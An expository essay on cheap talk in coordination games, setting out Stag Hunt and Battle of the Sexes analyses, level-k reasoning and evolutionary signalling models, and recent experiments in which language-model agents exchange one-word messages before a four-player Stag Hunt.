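# Cheap talk and coordination: whether one-word signals let AI agents settle on a shared action

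## The games, the messages and the terms

Cheap talk is a term from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It means communication that is free, that does not commit the speaker to anything, and that listeners cannot check before they act. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, called it "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". Telling a friend which restaurant you are heading for is cheap talk, but paying a deposit there is not.

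Cheap talk affects payoffs only through people's responses to it. Some economists have used the name dismissively, reasoning that people have no reason to tell the truth if talk is free. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, call this a verbal confusion because it ignores the effect of those responses.

Cheap talk is most plainly useful in coordination games, which have more than one stable outcome and in which each player's best action depends on matching or fitting what the others do. People usually handle such problems by talking. It is less clear whether AI agents can do the same, and the question now matters in practice because some coding tools have agents from different companies work on the same code, as Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. In the central experiment here, from *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*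 (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), four language models each broadcast one word before choosing an action. Cooperation rose from 0% to 96.7% in that version of the paper, and from 0% to 48.3% in the later version with the same title (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2026).

### Three small games

A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. A coordination game has several equilibria. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) note in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* that the theory alone therefore does not predict which one the players will reach.

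The three two-player games below differ in how hard it is for the players to coordinate. Each cell lists the first player's payoff, then the second player's.

| Game (action A / action B) | Both choose A | First A, second B | First B, second A | Both choose B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure matching (Eatery 1 / Eatery 2) | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Battle of the Sexes (opera / fight) | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
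| Stag Hunt (stag / hare) | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The matching game simplifies an example in Farrell and Rabin. Two colleagues want to eat together at one of two places and do not care which. Meeting at either place is an equilibrium, and neither equilibrium is better. They fail only if they choose different places.

In the Battle of the Sexes, two people would again rather be together than apart, but one prefers the opera and the other a boxing match. There are still two equilibria, and each player prefers a different one, so talking about where to go is partly a negotiation.

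The Stag Hunt has no such conflict, because both players agree that hunting stag together is best. The game comes from a story in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, in which hunters can catch a deer if they all stay at their posts, but a passing hare may tempt one of them away. The payoffs in the table are from *The Stag Hunt* (2001), a lecture by the philosopher Skyrms, who made the game a model of the social contract. Hunting hare is also an equilibrium, because a player who hunts stag alone gets nothing.

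Doubt about the other person holds people back here. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose stag or hare expects 2 from stag (half of 4) and a certain 3 from hare. With these payoffs, stag is the better choice only if the other hunter is more than 75% likely to join. Skyrms contrasts this with the better-known Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. In a Stag Hunt, cooperating is in a player's own interest if they trust the other player enough.

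In the table, a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other hunter does. In a version that Farrell and Rabin describe, a rabbit hunter gets 8 alone but only 7 alongside a competitor, and so gains by lying to send the other person after the stag. In the game that the language models played, a hare hunter has no such reason to lie.

### Four hunters

In *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games*, Carlsson and van Damme (1991) define the stag hunt for any number of players. Each player chooses between a safe strategy with a fixed payoff and a risky one whose payoff rises with the number of players who choose it. Madmoun and Lahlou used a harsh four-player version, in which hunting stag earns a player 10 points if all four do it and 0 otherwise. Hunting hare always earns 3 points.

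With fixed choices, the game has exactly two equilibria: everyone hunts stag, or everyone hunts hare. A player who switches alone gets 3 instead of 10 in the first case, and 0 instead of 3 in the second. A group split between stag and hare is not in equilibrium. With three stag hunters and one hare hunter, for example, each player would gain by switching alone.

Now take one player who wants as many points as possible, and call *q* the chance that all three others hunt stag. Stag is worth 10*q* on average and hare is worth 3, so stag is the better choice only if

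10*q* > 3, that is, *q* > 0.3.

The 30% threshold applies to the chance that all three other players hunt stag. If each does so independently with probability *p*, then *q* = *p*³, and the condition becomes *p*³ > 0.3, or *p* > 0.669. Each of the others must therefore be about 67% likely to hunt stag before it makes sense to join them.

The size of the group is the main reason hunting stag is risky. With the same payoffs and only two hunters, 30% confidence in the other person would be enough, so a player who had no idea what the other would do should hunt stag. The required confidence in each of the others rises to 55% with three hunters, 87% with ten and 99.9% with a thousand. David Hume noticed the problem in the eighteenth century, writing that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot. Skyrms reads this as a Stag Hunt in which every added player makes the problem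 of trust worse.

The 67% figure assumes that the three other players choose independently and that only the current round counts. If the three are likely to move together, say because they are copies of the same model, then 30% confidence that the group will hunt stag is enough. In a game of several rounds, a player might hunt stag at worse odds, giving up 3 points now in the hope of persuading the others to hunt stag in later rounds.

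Messages do not change the payoffs. A player who hears "stag" three times faces the same 10, 3 and 0 as before, and the same threshold. If that player maximises expected points, a message can change the choice only by moving *q* from one side of 0.3 to the other. Suppose a hunter starts out thinking that each of the three others is 50% likely to hunt stag. The chance that all three do so is 12.5%, so stag is worth 1.25 points, less than the 3 points from hare. If the messages raise the estimate to 80% each, the joint chance is 51% and stag is worth 5.1 points. If they raise it only to 60%, stag is worth 2.2 points and the hunter stays with hare.

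A broadcast has another advantage over a private hint, because everybody hears it. My word may make you more willing to hunt stag, and since I know you heard it, I have more reason to expect you to do so. The broadcast also makes the players' choices less independent than assumed, in a way that helps them coordinate.

### Coordinating without a word

People can often coordinate without communicating. The economist Thomas Schelling asked students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate, and the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. The station stood out, and each person could expect the other to notice that, even though a meeting there was worth no more than one elsewhere. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) made such solutions famous as focal points.

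In an example from Aharon and colleagues, two people each pick a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if the numbers match. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs match, so picking at random would succeed one time in a hundred. People do much better because many of them choose 1, 50 or 100.

Language models also have focal points, though not always the same ones as people. Aharon and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they tended to choose options in the middle of the set. Longer reasoning did not help, and some models wrote elaborate justifications and then chose the first option on a shuffled list.

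A focal point can also be a poor outcome. Farrell and Rabin imagine a town where the obvious meeting place is a mediocre diner at the railway station. Two people who cannot talk may sensibly meet there, for a payoff of 1 each, when one sentence would have let them meet at a good restaurant for a payoff of 3 each. The Stag Hunt poses a different problem because both outcomes could stand out, stag because it is best for everyone and hare because it is safe.

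### What a message can be about, and what it can look like

Some messages are about what the speaker intends to do, such as "I'm off to Eatery 2." Others are about a fact that only the speaker knows. In another example from Farrell and Rabin, a job applicant knows her own ability but the employer does not, and she only has to say which job would suit her. Her ability is fixed before she speaks, but someone who announces an intention can say one thing and do another, or change plans after hearing what the others said. In a Stag Hunt, every player knows the rules and the payoffs, so the useful messages are about intentions.

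Hayler and colleagues use a game about a hidden fact. One player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog. The other, Bob, doesn't see the animal but can guess which it was. They share a gain of 10 points if he is right and a loss of 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off without losing points. The light would let Bob identify the animal if both players knew that "on" meant cat, or if both knew that it meant dog. It would mislead him if Alice had one rule in mind and he had the other.

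Such a rule is a signal convention. It links a signal to an action or a fact, and each player follows it because the others do. For the Stag Hunt, it helps to distinguish three kinds of signal by how much of that link the players already have when the game begins.

An action-naming word is the name of an available move, such as "stag", so anyone who has read the rules can tell which move it refers to.

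A general cooperative word has an ordinary, friendly meaning but doesn't name an action. Madmoun and Lahlou report that some models sent "together", from which the listener must make the easy inference that being together in this game means hunting stag. The line between these words and action names isn't perfectly sharp. Some models sent "hunt", which looks like an action name but appears in both choices, "Hunt Stag" and "Hunt Hare".

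An arbitrary signal has no prior meaning in the game at all. Alice's light is one. In a Stag Hunt, numbers can play the part: the experiments in *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) restricted pairs of models to numerical messages, and after one common exchange, 4s from one side and 3s from the other, the model with cooperative instructions hunted stag in nine runs and hare in nine. (The numbers were not pure noise, since 4 was the reward for stag.)

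Standard game theory does not distinguish between these kinds. Farrell and Rabin point out that their job applicant could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, and the arrangement would be just as stable if the employer understood the code. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, explains that traditional theory treats a shared language as irrelevant because it changes neither the payoffs nor the set of signals that could in principle work. Crawford adds that it plainly matters a great deal in practice. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the word has to name the action.

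### How a language model plays, and how to score it

A language-model agent is a language model that receives a game's rules and history as text and answers with a message or an action. In the experiment by Madmoun and Lahlou, each round took two prompts. The first gave the model its player number, the payoffs, everything said and done in earlier rounds, and its sole objective, which was to maximise its own score. The model had to reply with some step-by-step reasoning and then one word. A program collected the four words and put them in a second prompt, to which the model had to reply with more reasoning and a choice of "Hunt Stag" or "Hunt Hare". The models did not train between rounds and relied on the text in their prompts.

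That text suggested what the words might be for. The second prompt asked the model to analyse them with the question "Do they signal an intent to cooperate?" and to consider whether they were a trick. The calculation above also leaves out the possibility that a model might choose stag because the prompt now contains the word "stag" several times, without any real belief about the other players. Counting stag choices cannot show which explanation is correct.

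Researchers count those choices in two ways. The group cooperation rate is the share of rounds in which every player hunts stag. The individual cooperation rate is the share of all players' choices that are stag. The two rates can differ widely because one player choosing hare is enough to stop a round from counting as group cooperation. If three players always hunt stag and the fourth never does, the individual rate is 75% and the group rate is zero.

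*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) reports both rates for the same four-player game. With all four models playing freely, the group rate was 77% and the individual rate 89%. Independent choices at 89% would have produced unanimous rounds only 63% of the time, so the choices other than stag must have been concentrated in the same rounds. When the models knew that each could read only its two neighbours' words, the group rate was 5% and the individual rate 35%. When one player always said "stag" and hunted hare, no round could succeed, yet the other three still chose stag half the time. They averaged 1.5 points a round, while hunting hare every time would have earned them 3.

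## What game theory predicts when rational players can talk first

The three hunters who trusted a liar's "stag" would have earned more by ignoring it. Ignoring messages is sensible when speakers' words bear no relation to their plans, and speakers have no reason to make their words match their plans when nobody is listening. These behaviors reinforce each other and can lead to what game theorists call a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and everyone ignores them.

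Suppose that each player in the four-player Stag Hunt says a random word and then hunts hare, whatever the others have said. This is an equilibrium, because no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Saying "stag" has no effect, because the others ignore it. A player who hunts stag alone gets 0 instead of 3. Listening to the others doesn't help, because their words are random.

In any game, an equilibrium without talk is still an equilibrium when players can talk first, because they can all ignore what was said and play it anyway. As Farrell and Rabin put it, "it is always consistent with rationality to treat cheap talk as meaningless." Although talk can add new outcomes, it can't rule out the old ones, so theory alone never guarantees that talk helps.

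When a game has too many equilibria, economists usually discard the implausible ones with extra rules called refinements. Crawford explains in the 1998 survey that traditional refinements fail for cheap talk because they depend only on payoffs, which the messages don't directly affect.

Farrell and Rabin find babbling absurd among people who share a language. In their view, listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Listeners therefore understand the message, though it may still fail because they doubt it.

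Crawford (2017), in *Non-Equilibrium Strategic Thinking and the Role of Abstract or Natural-Language Communication*, considers only equilibria in which players take words literally. A two-player Stag Hunt still has two of these. In one, the speaker says "stag" and both hunt stag. In the other, the speaker says "hare" and both hunt hare. Predicting which one will occur requires a further assumption about when people believe each other.

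### Farrell's model of agreement

In 1987, Farrell modeled two firms that could enter a market with room for only one. Rasmusen (2001), in *Notes on Item 30*, points to the model's key property, which is that the announcements settle which firm enters if one says "In" and the other says "Out". The payoffs follow the Battle of the Sexes, and the example below uses the 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier table.

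The players announce their plans at the same moment. If the two plans form an equilibrium, such as both going to the opera, the players treat them as an agreement and carry it out. They ignore any other pair. The agreement works as a focal point the players created themselves, and neither gains by breaking it alone.

Farrell also assumes that the players behave symmetrically, since nothing determines which of them should give way. Each therefore goes to their own favourite event with the same probability, *p*.

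Without talk, going to your own favourite pays 2 if the other player gives way, so it is worth 2(1 − *p*) on average. Giving way pays 1 if the other player insists, so it is worth *p*. Players will mix the two only if they are worth the same:

2(1 − *p*) = *p*, so *p* = 2/3.

The players meet if exactly one of them gives way, which happens with probability 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9, or about 44%. Each player earns 2/3 of a point on average and would earn more if they always met, even at the event that player likes less.

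With one round of announcements before play, each player names their own favourite with probability *q*. If the announcements differ, the players act as they would without talk, which gives each an expected payoff of 2/3.

- Naming your own favourite is worth 2(1 − *q*) + (2/3)*q*.
- Naming the other player's favourite is worth *q* + (2/3)(1 − *q*).

The two are equal when *q* = 4/5. The announcements then agree with probability 2 × 4/5 × 1/5 = 8/25, or 32%. In the other 68% of cases the players still have their 4/9 chance of meeting by luck. Altogether they meet with probability

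8/25 + (17/25 × 4/9) = 28/45, or about 62%.

Talk helps, but each player's average payoff is only 14/15, still slightly less than the 1 point from always letting the other choose.

More rounds of talk add little. With two rounds, failing to agree in the first matters less because the players get another chance. They therefore insist on their favourite in the first round 16 times out of 17, and the overall chance of meeting rises only to 66.4%. With unlimited rounds, it approaches two thirds. *Modeling Behavior in Novel Strategic Situations via Level-k Thinking* (Crawford, 2008) gives Farrell's limit as 2/(1 + *a*) when the favourite event is worth *a* times as much as the other. If the favourite is worth nine times as much, the limit is only 20%. It reaches 100% only when *a* is 1, meaning that each player values the two events equally.

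The losses have a limit. Farrell and Rabin cite a 1994 result by Rabin that, with enough rounds of talk, each player can expect at least the payoff from the other's favourite equilibrium, which is 1 point here. This is because a player can always give up and let the other choose.

Farrell and Rabin also mention a way to remove the conflict. Each player says "odd" or "even" at random. If the words match, they go to the opera, and if the words differ, they go to the fight. Neither can change the odds, because the other's word is random. They always meet and earn 1.5 points each on average, even though neither word names an action. But both must already know the rule, and Farrell and Rabin think people are more likely to argue for their favourites.

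A simpler remedy is to let only one person speak. In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, Ellingsen and Östling note that their model and Farrell's 1988 work both predict that the players will then always coordinate on the speaker's favourite event.

In a Stag Hunt, all the players prefer the same outcome. Farrell's 1988 paper predicts that if only one player can speak, naming that outcome will bring it about. Under the 1987 rule, everyone could also say "stag", treat the matching words as an agreement and hunt stag. Both arguments rely on a weak assumption, that the players believe each other.

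### Aumann's objection

The game theorist Robert Aumann challenged that assumption in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990), using a version of the Stag Hunt in which a hare hunter does better if the other player hunts stag. Two stag hunters get 9 each, and two hare hunters get 7 each. If they split, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 8. Hunting stag is risky because it does better on average only if the other player is more than 87.5% likely to hunt stag too.

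Suppose Artemis plans to hunt hare. She would still like Calliope to hunt stag, so she has a reason to say "I will hunt stag." An honest stag hunter would say the same, so Calliope learns nothing from hearing it. Aumann concluded that talk would not lead these players to hunt stag.

Farrell and Rabin distinguish two properties of a message about the speaker's plans. The message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true. In Aumann's game, "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter whose partner hunts stag earns 9 by joining and 8 by hunting hare. It is not self-signalling, because a player who plans to hunt hare also wants the partner to believe it.

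Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, turn these ideas into inequalities. Write *g*(*a*, *b*) for the speaker's payoff when the speaker does *a* and the listener does *b*, and *R*(*a*) for the listener's best response to *a*. The action *a* is self-committing if

*g*(*a*, *R*(*a*)) > *g*(*a*′, *R*(*a*)) for every other action *a*′ of the speaker.

The whole game is self-signalling if, for every action *a* of the speaker,

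*g*(*a*, *R*(*a*)) > *g*(*a*, *b*) for every other action *b* of the listener.

The second condition is that, whatever you plan to do, you want the other player to respond correctly to it. Aumann's game fails this condition because a player who hunts hare gets 7 if the partner responds correctly by also hunting hare, but 8 if the partner is fooled into hunting stag.

Aumann's argument arguably depends on intuitions about whom to trust, because when payoffs are known, standard equilibrium theory allows players to hunt stag after talking. Baliga and Morris add private information, so that the answer follows from standard theory alone. In their example, two firms decide whether to invest. Investing costs 90 and returns 100 if both firms invest, but nothing if only one does. Each firm also receives an extra *x* whenever the other invests, whether or not it invests itself.

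There is a one-in-five chance that the first firm's cost is 110, in which case it will never invest. Only the first firm knows this cost. The second firm's average gain from investing is at most (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 90) = −10, so without talk neither firm invests.

Suppose the first firm can announce its cost. If *x* is −1, a high-cost firm doesn't want the other to invest, so it admits its high cost. A low-cost announcement is therefore credible, and both firms invest when they hear it. If *x* is +1, a high-cost firm gains by claiming a low cost, and no equilibrium includes investment. Raising *x* makes joint investment more valuable to both firms but prevents the honest communication they need to achieve it.

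### The four-player game

The language models' Stag Hunt is exactly on the border between these two cases, because a hare hunter's payoff doesn't depend on what the others choose. The second column of the table shows whether a speaker would carry out the plan if believed, and the third shows what a speaker with the opposite plan would gain by lying.

| Message | Self-committing? | Gain from lying |
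|---|---|---|
| "I'm off to Eatery 2" (pure matching) | Yes | A loss: 0 instead of 3 |
| "I will cooperate" (Prisoner's Dilemma) | No | Yes: the other's cooperation always helps |
| "I will hunt stag" (Aumann's payoffs) | Yes | Yes: 8 instead of 7 |
| "Stag" (four players, 10 or 0 against 3) | Yes, if all four say it and believe each other | None: 3 either way |

The condition in the last row matters because one believed message is enough for two hunters to coordinate, but in a group of four, a listener who fully trusts the speaker still has to worry about what the other two listeners will do.

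Whether "stag" counts as self-signalling here depends on how one treats ties. When discussing their example, Baliga and Morris require only that *x* be zero or less, which the four-player game satisfies. Their formal definition uses strict inequalities and assumes there are no ties, so it doesn't cover this case. A hare hunter has no reason to lie or to be honest. This removes the motive for deception that Aumann's argument relies on, but the word "stag" is informative only if hare hunters tend not to say it.

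How much they must avoid it depends on what the listener believed beforehand. For example, a hunter might think that each of the other three is 50% likely to be planning to hunt stag, and then hear "stag" from all of them. This example assumes that the others plan independently and that those planning to hunt stag always say so.

If hare hunters always say "stag" as well, the estimate stays at 50% each. If they toss a coin between "stag" and "hare", the estimate rises to two thirds each. The chance that all three will hunt stag is then 8/27, so stag is worth 2.96 points, just below the 3 from hare. If hare hunters say "stag" only 40% of the time, the estimate rises to 71% each and stag is worth 3.64 points. With these starting beliefs, even a mild tendency towards honesty tips the decision. (The calculation treats everyone's plans as fixed. Three calls of "stag" might also win over some players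 who were planning to hunt hare.)

A second problem is that undecided players also have a good reason to say "stag". The word might persuade the others, and the speaker can still choose hare after hearing the replies. Ellingsen and Östling describe a 2007 result by Pei-yu Lo for the two-player game. If the players share a language and reason carefully about each other, both send "stag", because announcing hare is never better and sometimes worse. Listeners therefore can't use the message to tell bold players from cautious ones, and both actions remain possible.

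### Replies to Aumann, starting with a small cost of lying

Farrell and Rabin accepted the force of Aumann's argument but suspected that talk would still "do a good deal" to get the hunters to choose stag. In most laboratory tests, people do hunt stag more often after such messages. In a 2017 lecture, Crawford suggests two reasons why Aumann's prediction might fail. First, Aumann assumes that the players already have a particular equilibrium in mind, when their main problem is not knowing what the others will do. Few people would assume that an announcement of "stag" influences nobody. Second, the analysis limits players to a fixed list of announcements, although they could say much more. They could argue, for example, that stag is risky for both of them but still the better bet, which they can't do with only one word.

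Another reply is that people dislike lying, at least slightly. In the four-player game, even the slightest dislike is enough to make a hare hunter honest, because the hunter gains nothing by lying. Under Aumann's payoffs, a successful lie gains the hunter 1 point, so the dislike has to outweigh that point multiplied by the chance that the lie changes the other hunter's choice.

A preference for honesty when lying would yield the same payoff can still matter in Aumann's game if players adapt over time. Ellingsen and Östling cite a 2008 evolutionary model by Demichelis and Weibull in which this preference leads to the efficient outcome, whether one player speaks or both do.

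However, a single round still has the bad equilibrium even if everyone is honest. If four honest hunters all expect the others to hunt hare, they will all say "hare" and hunt hare, which confirms their expectations. If one of them said "stag" instead, the other three would still have said "hare".

### Players who reason only a few steps ahead

Equilibrium theory assumes that players predict one another correctly, which is hard for people new to a game. Level-k models assume that players make simpler guesses. A level-0 player chooses at random. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, even though there might not be any actual level-0 players. A level-2 player chooses the best response to level-1 players, and so on.

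Experiments give these models some support. Crawford's 2008 slides describe a study in which 88 people each played 16 guessing games with no feedback. The models predicted specific numbers, often out of several hundred possible guesses, and 43 players each matched one rule exactly in at least seven games. Twenty followed level 1, twelve level 2, three level 3 and eight the equilibrium.

Crawford's *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003) modeled messages between enemies when some players' reasoning is limited, starting from the Allies' feint at Calais before the Normandy landings. In the model, fully rational players exploit those who reason less deeply. Ellingsen and Östling adapted the approach to games in which players may want to help each other. They assume that level-0 players act at random but announce their actions truthfully, and that everyone else tells the truth when lying would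 gain them nothing.

With Aumann's payoffs and no messages, a level-1 hunter expects 4.5 from stag and 7.5 from hare against a partner who chooses at random, so it hunts hare. A level-2 hunter expects its partner to hunt hare and does the same, as do hunters at every higher level.

When only one player can speak, a level-1 speaker expects the listener to act at random whatever the message, so the speaker hunts hare and says so. A level-1 listener believes whatever the speaker announces. A level-2 speaker expects to be believed, so it says "stag" and hunts stag. A level-2 listener expects to hear "hare", but if it hears "stag", it assumes the speaker is an honest level-0 player and hunts stag too. Both players hunt stag whenever the speaker is at level 2 or higher.

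When both players can speak, level-1 players believe the word they hear and respond to it, but they can't predict their own action, so they pick their own word at random. Players at level 2 and above say "stag" and hunt stag, and a level-1 partner who hears them does the same. Only a pair of level-1 players can fail to hunt stag together. Each follows the other's random word, so they both hunt stag a quarter of the time.

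Crawford's 2008 slides illustrate the Battle of the Sexes with a population of 40% level-1 players, 30% level-2, 20% level-3 and 10% level-4. The last row of this table applies the same shares to the Stag Hunt. The table's percentages are the share of pairs who meet or, in the Stag Hunt, who both hunt stag.

| Game and model | No messages | One speaks | Both speak once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes, Farrell's equilibrium | 44% | 100% | 62% |
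| Battle of the Sexes, limited reasoning | 48% | 100% | 72% |
| Stag Hunt (Aumann's payoffs), limited reasoning | 0% | 60% | 88% |

(Crawford's slides print 68% where the table has 72%, but the outcomes and population shares listed there add up to 72%.)

In the Battle of the Sexes, letting both players talk works worse than letting only one talk, because the second speaker can contradict the first. Two-way talk works better in the Stag Hunt, where the extra message provides reassurance, but Ellingsen and Östling calculate that it becomes worse on average than one-way talk once more than two thirds of players are at level 1, because of mismatches between those players.

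Their results also cover larger groups, under conditions that the four-player Stag Hunt meets. If everyone can speak and everyone is at level 2 or higher, all four say "stag" and hunt stag. A single speaker is not enough, because a level-1 listener who believes the speaker still expects the other two listeners to choose at random. The listener therefore sees a 25% chance that the other three players will all hunt stag, which is below the 30% needed, and hunts hare. Players at higher levels foresee this and hunt hare as well.

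Level-1 players also make coordination more likely to fail in larger groups. If 40% of players are at level 1 and choose their word at random, each player says "stag" 80% of the time, and all members say it in only 41% of groups of four. In the model, the other groups fail because anyone who hears a single "hare" gives up on the stag.

All of this depends on players having some preference for the truth. Ellingsen and Östling acknowledge that without it, messages have no effect in their model. They also show that trusting listeners can suffer when interests diverge. In one of their two-player games, players who can't talk reach the only equilibrium, which gives the first player 3 and the second 2. If the first player can speak, a level-2 speaker announces the other action, and if the listener believes the message and responds to it, the speaker gets 4 and the listener gets 0.

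The model also applies only if the words have a literal meaning, and it covers statements of intent, such as "I plan to hunt stag." Ellingsen and Östling expect a request, such as "I want you to hunt stag", to work differently, because it may reveal nothing about what the speaker will do. A word like "together" could express an intention or a request, and a number that the players have never used before might express neither.

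## How symbols without meaning acquire one in evolutionary models and trained agents

A number that nobody has used before can acquire a meaning if players keep using it and some uses are rewarded more than others. The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest case in *Convention* (1969). A sender sees which of two equally likely states the world is in and sends one of two signals, say red or green. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses one of two acts. Each state has one right act, and both players get 1 point if the receiver chooses it and nothing otherwise. Alice's light, which could tell Bob whether she had seen a cat or a dog, is a signal in this kind of game.

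Two signal conventions work perfectly here. Red can mean state 1 and green state 2, or the other way round. There are also babbling equilibria, in which the receiver is right half the time by luck. Skyrms (2017) points out in *Evolution, Norms, and the Social Contract* that the players have no reason to prefer one convention to the other. They could agree on a convention if they already had a language, but the game is meant to explain how they could get a language in the first place.

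### How two signals get their meanings

*Signals* (Skyrms 2008), a draft of a later book, models learning with urns of coloured balls. The sender has one urn for each state, each starting with one red ball and one green. The receiver has one urn for each signal, each starting with one ball for each act. Each player draws at random from the urn for the current state or signal. After a success, each adds another ball of the kind just drawn to that urn, and after a failure they change nothing.

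Suppose that the first round brings state 1, and by chance the sender draws red and the receiver chooses act 1. After that, the sender has a two-in-three chance of sending red in state 1, and the receiver has the same chance of answering red with act 1.

This lucky round also affects state 2, which hasn't come up yet. The sender is still equally likely to draw red or green in that state. If it draws red, the receiver will probably choose act 1, which is wrong, so the round will succeed only one time in three, compared with half the time after green. The next visit to state 2 therefore strengthens red with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 and green with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Green tends to become the signal for state 2 because the receiver already favours act 1 after red. If the first success had come with green in state 1, the meanings would probably have been reversed.

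Neither player needs to know that the other exists. Skyrms cites a proof that in this simplest game the process ends in a perfect convention with probability one. The process slows down over time because one more ball matters less in an urn that already holds many, so an established meaning is hard to dislodge.

The proof covers two equally likely states. *Signals* (Skyrms, 2010) describes unequal probabilities as an obstacle for an evolving population. Suppose state 1 occurs 90% of the time and senders choose between red and green signals at random. A receiver who always chooses act 1 is right 90% of the time, while one who experiments by choosing act 1 after red and act 2 after green is right only half the time. Experimenters die out before senders have any reason to make their signals informative. When the states are equally likely, both kinds of receiver are right half the time, so experimenters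 are at no disadvantage.

Learners can also get stuck with signals that only partly work once there are three states and three signals. Suppose the sender uses red for both state 1 and state 2, and uses green and blue for state 3. The receiver answers red with act 1 or act 2 and answers the other two signals with act 3. They succeed two thirds of the time, and both would have to change to do better. If the sender alone switched to green in state 1, the receiver would choose act 3. The receiver can't improve alone because red doesn't tell it whether the state is 1 or 2.

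Chrupała (2026), in *The rise and evolution of a referential code*, simulated colonies of bee-like agents that could inherit a tendency to dance towards food and a tendency to follow dancers. This signalling evolved readily when food was moderately hard to find. It failed to evolve when food was so scarce that few bees had anything to report, or so plentiful that bees found it without help.

### Signals before a Stag Hunt

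In Lewis's game the signals are about a fact. In the Stag Hunt they have to be about what the players will do, and a wrong guess can be expensive. Evolutionary models of the game usually describe a large population in which players meet at random and strategies that earn more than average spread. In the standard version, called the replicator dynamics, the share *p* of players who use a strategy changes at the rate

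*p* × (the strategy's average payoff − the population's average payoff).

In the two-player game from the first section, hunting stag is the better choice only if the partner is more than 75% likely to join. Stag hunting therefore spreads to the whole population if more than 75% hunt stag at the start, and dies out if fewer do. If all starting shares are equally likely, everyone ends up hunting stag a quarter of the time. In the four-player game that the language models played, the threshold is 67%, so everyone ends up hunting stag a third of the time.

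If each player sends red or green before choosing an action, a strategy specifies which signal to send and how to respond to each signal, so there are eight strategies. In *Talking to Neighbors*, Zollman names the four ways of responding, each with a red-sending and a green-sending version.

| Type | Hunts stag with |
|---|---|
| Stag Hunter | Everyone |
| Nationalist | Players who send the same signal as the Nationalist |
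| Individualist | Players who send the other signal |
| Hare Hunter | Nobody |

Zollman reports the figures from the main simulations, which Skyrms presented in *Signals, Evolution and the Explanatory Power of Transient Information* (2002). Players got 15 each when both hunted stag and 7 each when both hunted hare. If only one hunted stag, that player got 0 and the hare hunter got 8. Hare hunters therefore prefer a partner who hunts stag, as in Aumann's example. Without signals, stag hunting spreads whenever more than half the population starts out doing it, so about 50% of starting points would lead to stag. With two meaningless signals, 75% of 10,000 random starting points led to everyone hunting stag, 13% to everyone hunting hare, and 11% to a mixture.

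The mixture, which is stable in this model, consists of equal numbers of red and green Individualists. They hunt stag with players who send the other signal and hare with players who send their own, and they average 11 points.

Signals help even though they often end up meaning nothing. In a random starting population, players who send red may happen to be a little more willing to hunt stag with one another than with the rest. Anyone who responds to that difference earns more, so stag hunting starts to spread. By the end everyone may hunt stag whatever signal they see, so the signals no longer predict anything. Skyrms calls this transient information. The signals stay informative only in the mixed outcome, where players still need them to know how to treat each other.

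Skyrms adds that signalling makes stag much more likely in models of both large and small populations, but doesn't guarantee it in either. Signalling raised the share of starting conditions that led to stag from about half to three quarters, under payoffs that favoured neither option before signals were added.

### The secret handshake

Signals can also help a population that has already settled on hare. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games*, imagined a mutant with a costless signal that no one else sends. Mutants hunt stag with anyone who sends the signal and hare with everyone else. Robson called this the "secret handshake".

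With Aumann's payoffs, two players earn 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt hare. If they split, the hare hunter earns 8 and the stag hunter earns 0. The natives all hunt hare and earn 7. Newcomers hunt hare with natives and hunt stag only with each other. If newcomers make up a share *s* of the population, each earns 7 with probability 1 − *s* and 9 with probability *s*, for an average of 7 + 2*s*. Newcomers earn more than natives however rare they are, so they spread until everyone hunts stag.

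A handshake needs a signal that hardly any natives send, so a babbling population whose members already use every signal is much safer from invasion. If half the natives send red, for example, newcomers who hunt stag with red senders will get 0 from nearly half their meetings.

Larger groups also make the handshake less effective. In the four-player game, newcomers can safely hunt stag only when all four players send the signal, so they average 3 + 7*s*³ points. When they make up 1% of the population, their advantage is only 0.000007 points a round, and chance events could easily wipe them out before they spread.

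Imitators send the signal but hunt hare anyway. Whether they ruin the handshake depends on the game. Let *x* be the share of signal senders who are genuine. Genuine members and imitators act the same way with natives, so only their meetings with other signal senders matter. Under Aumann's payoffs, genuine members earn an average of 9*x* from these meetings and imitators earn 8*x* + 7(1 − *x*), so genuine members do better only if *x* is above 7/8. The table gives the same calculation for other games.

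| Game | All genuine | Imitator among genuine members | Genuine members do better than imitators if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (3 for mutual cooperation, 4 for cheating a cooperator, 2 for mutual defection, 1 for the victim) | 3 | 4 | Never |
| Stag Hunt, Aumann's payoffs | 9 | 8 | More than 87.5% of signal senders are genuine |
| Stag Hunt, two players (10 or 0 against 3) | 10 | 3 | More than 30% are genuine |
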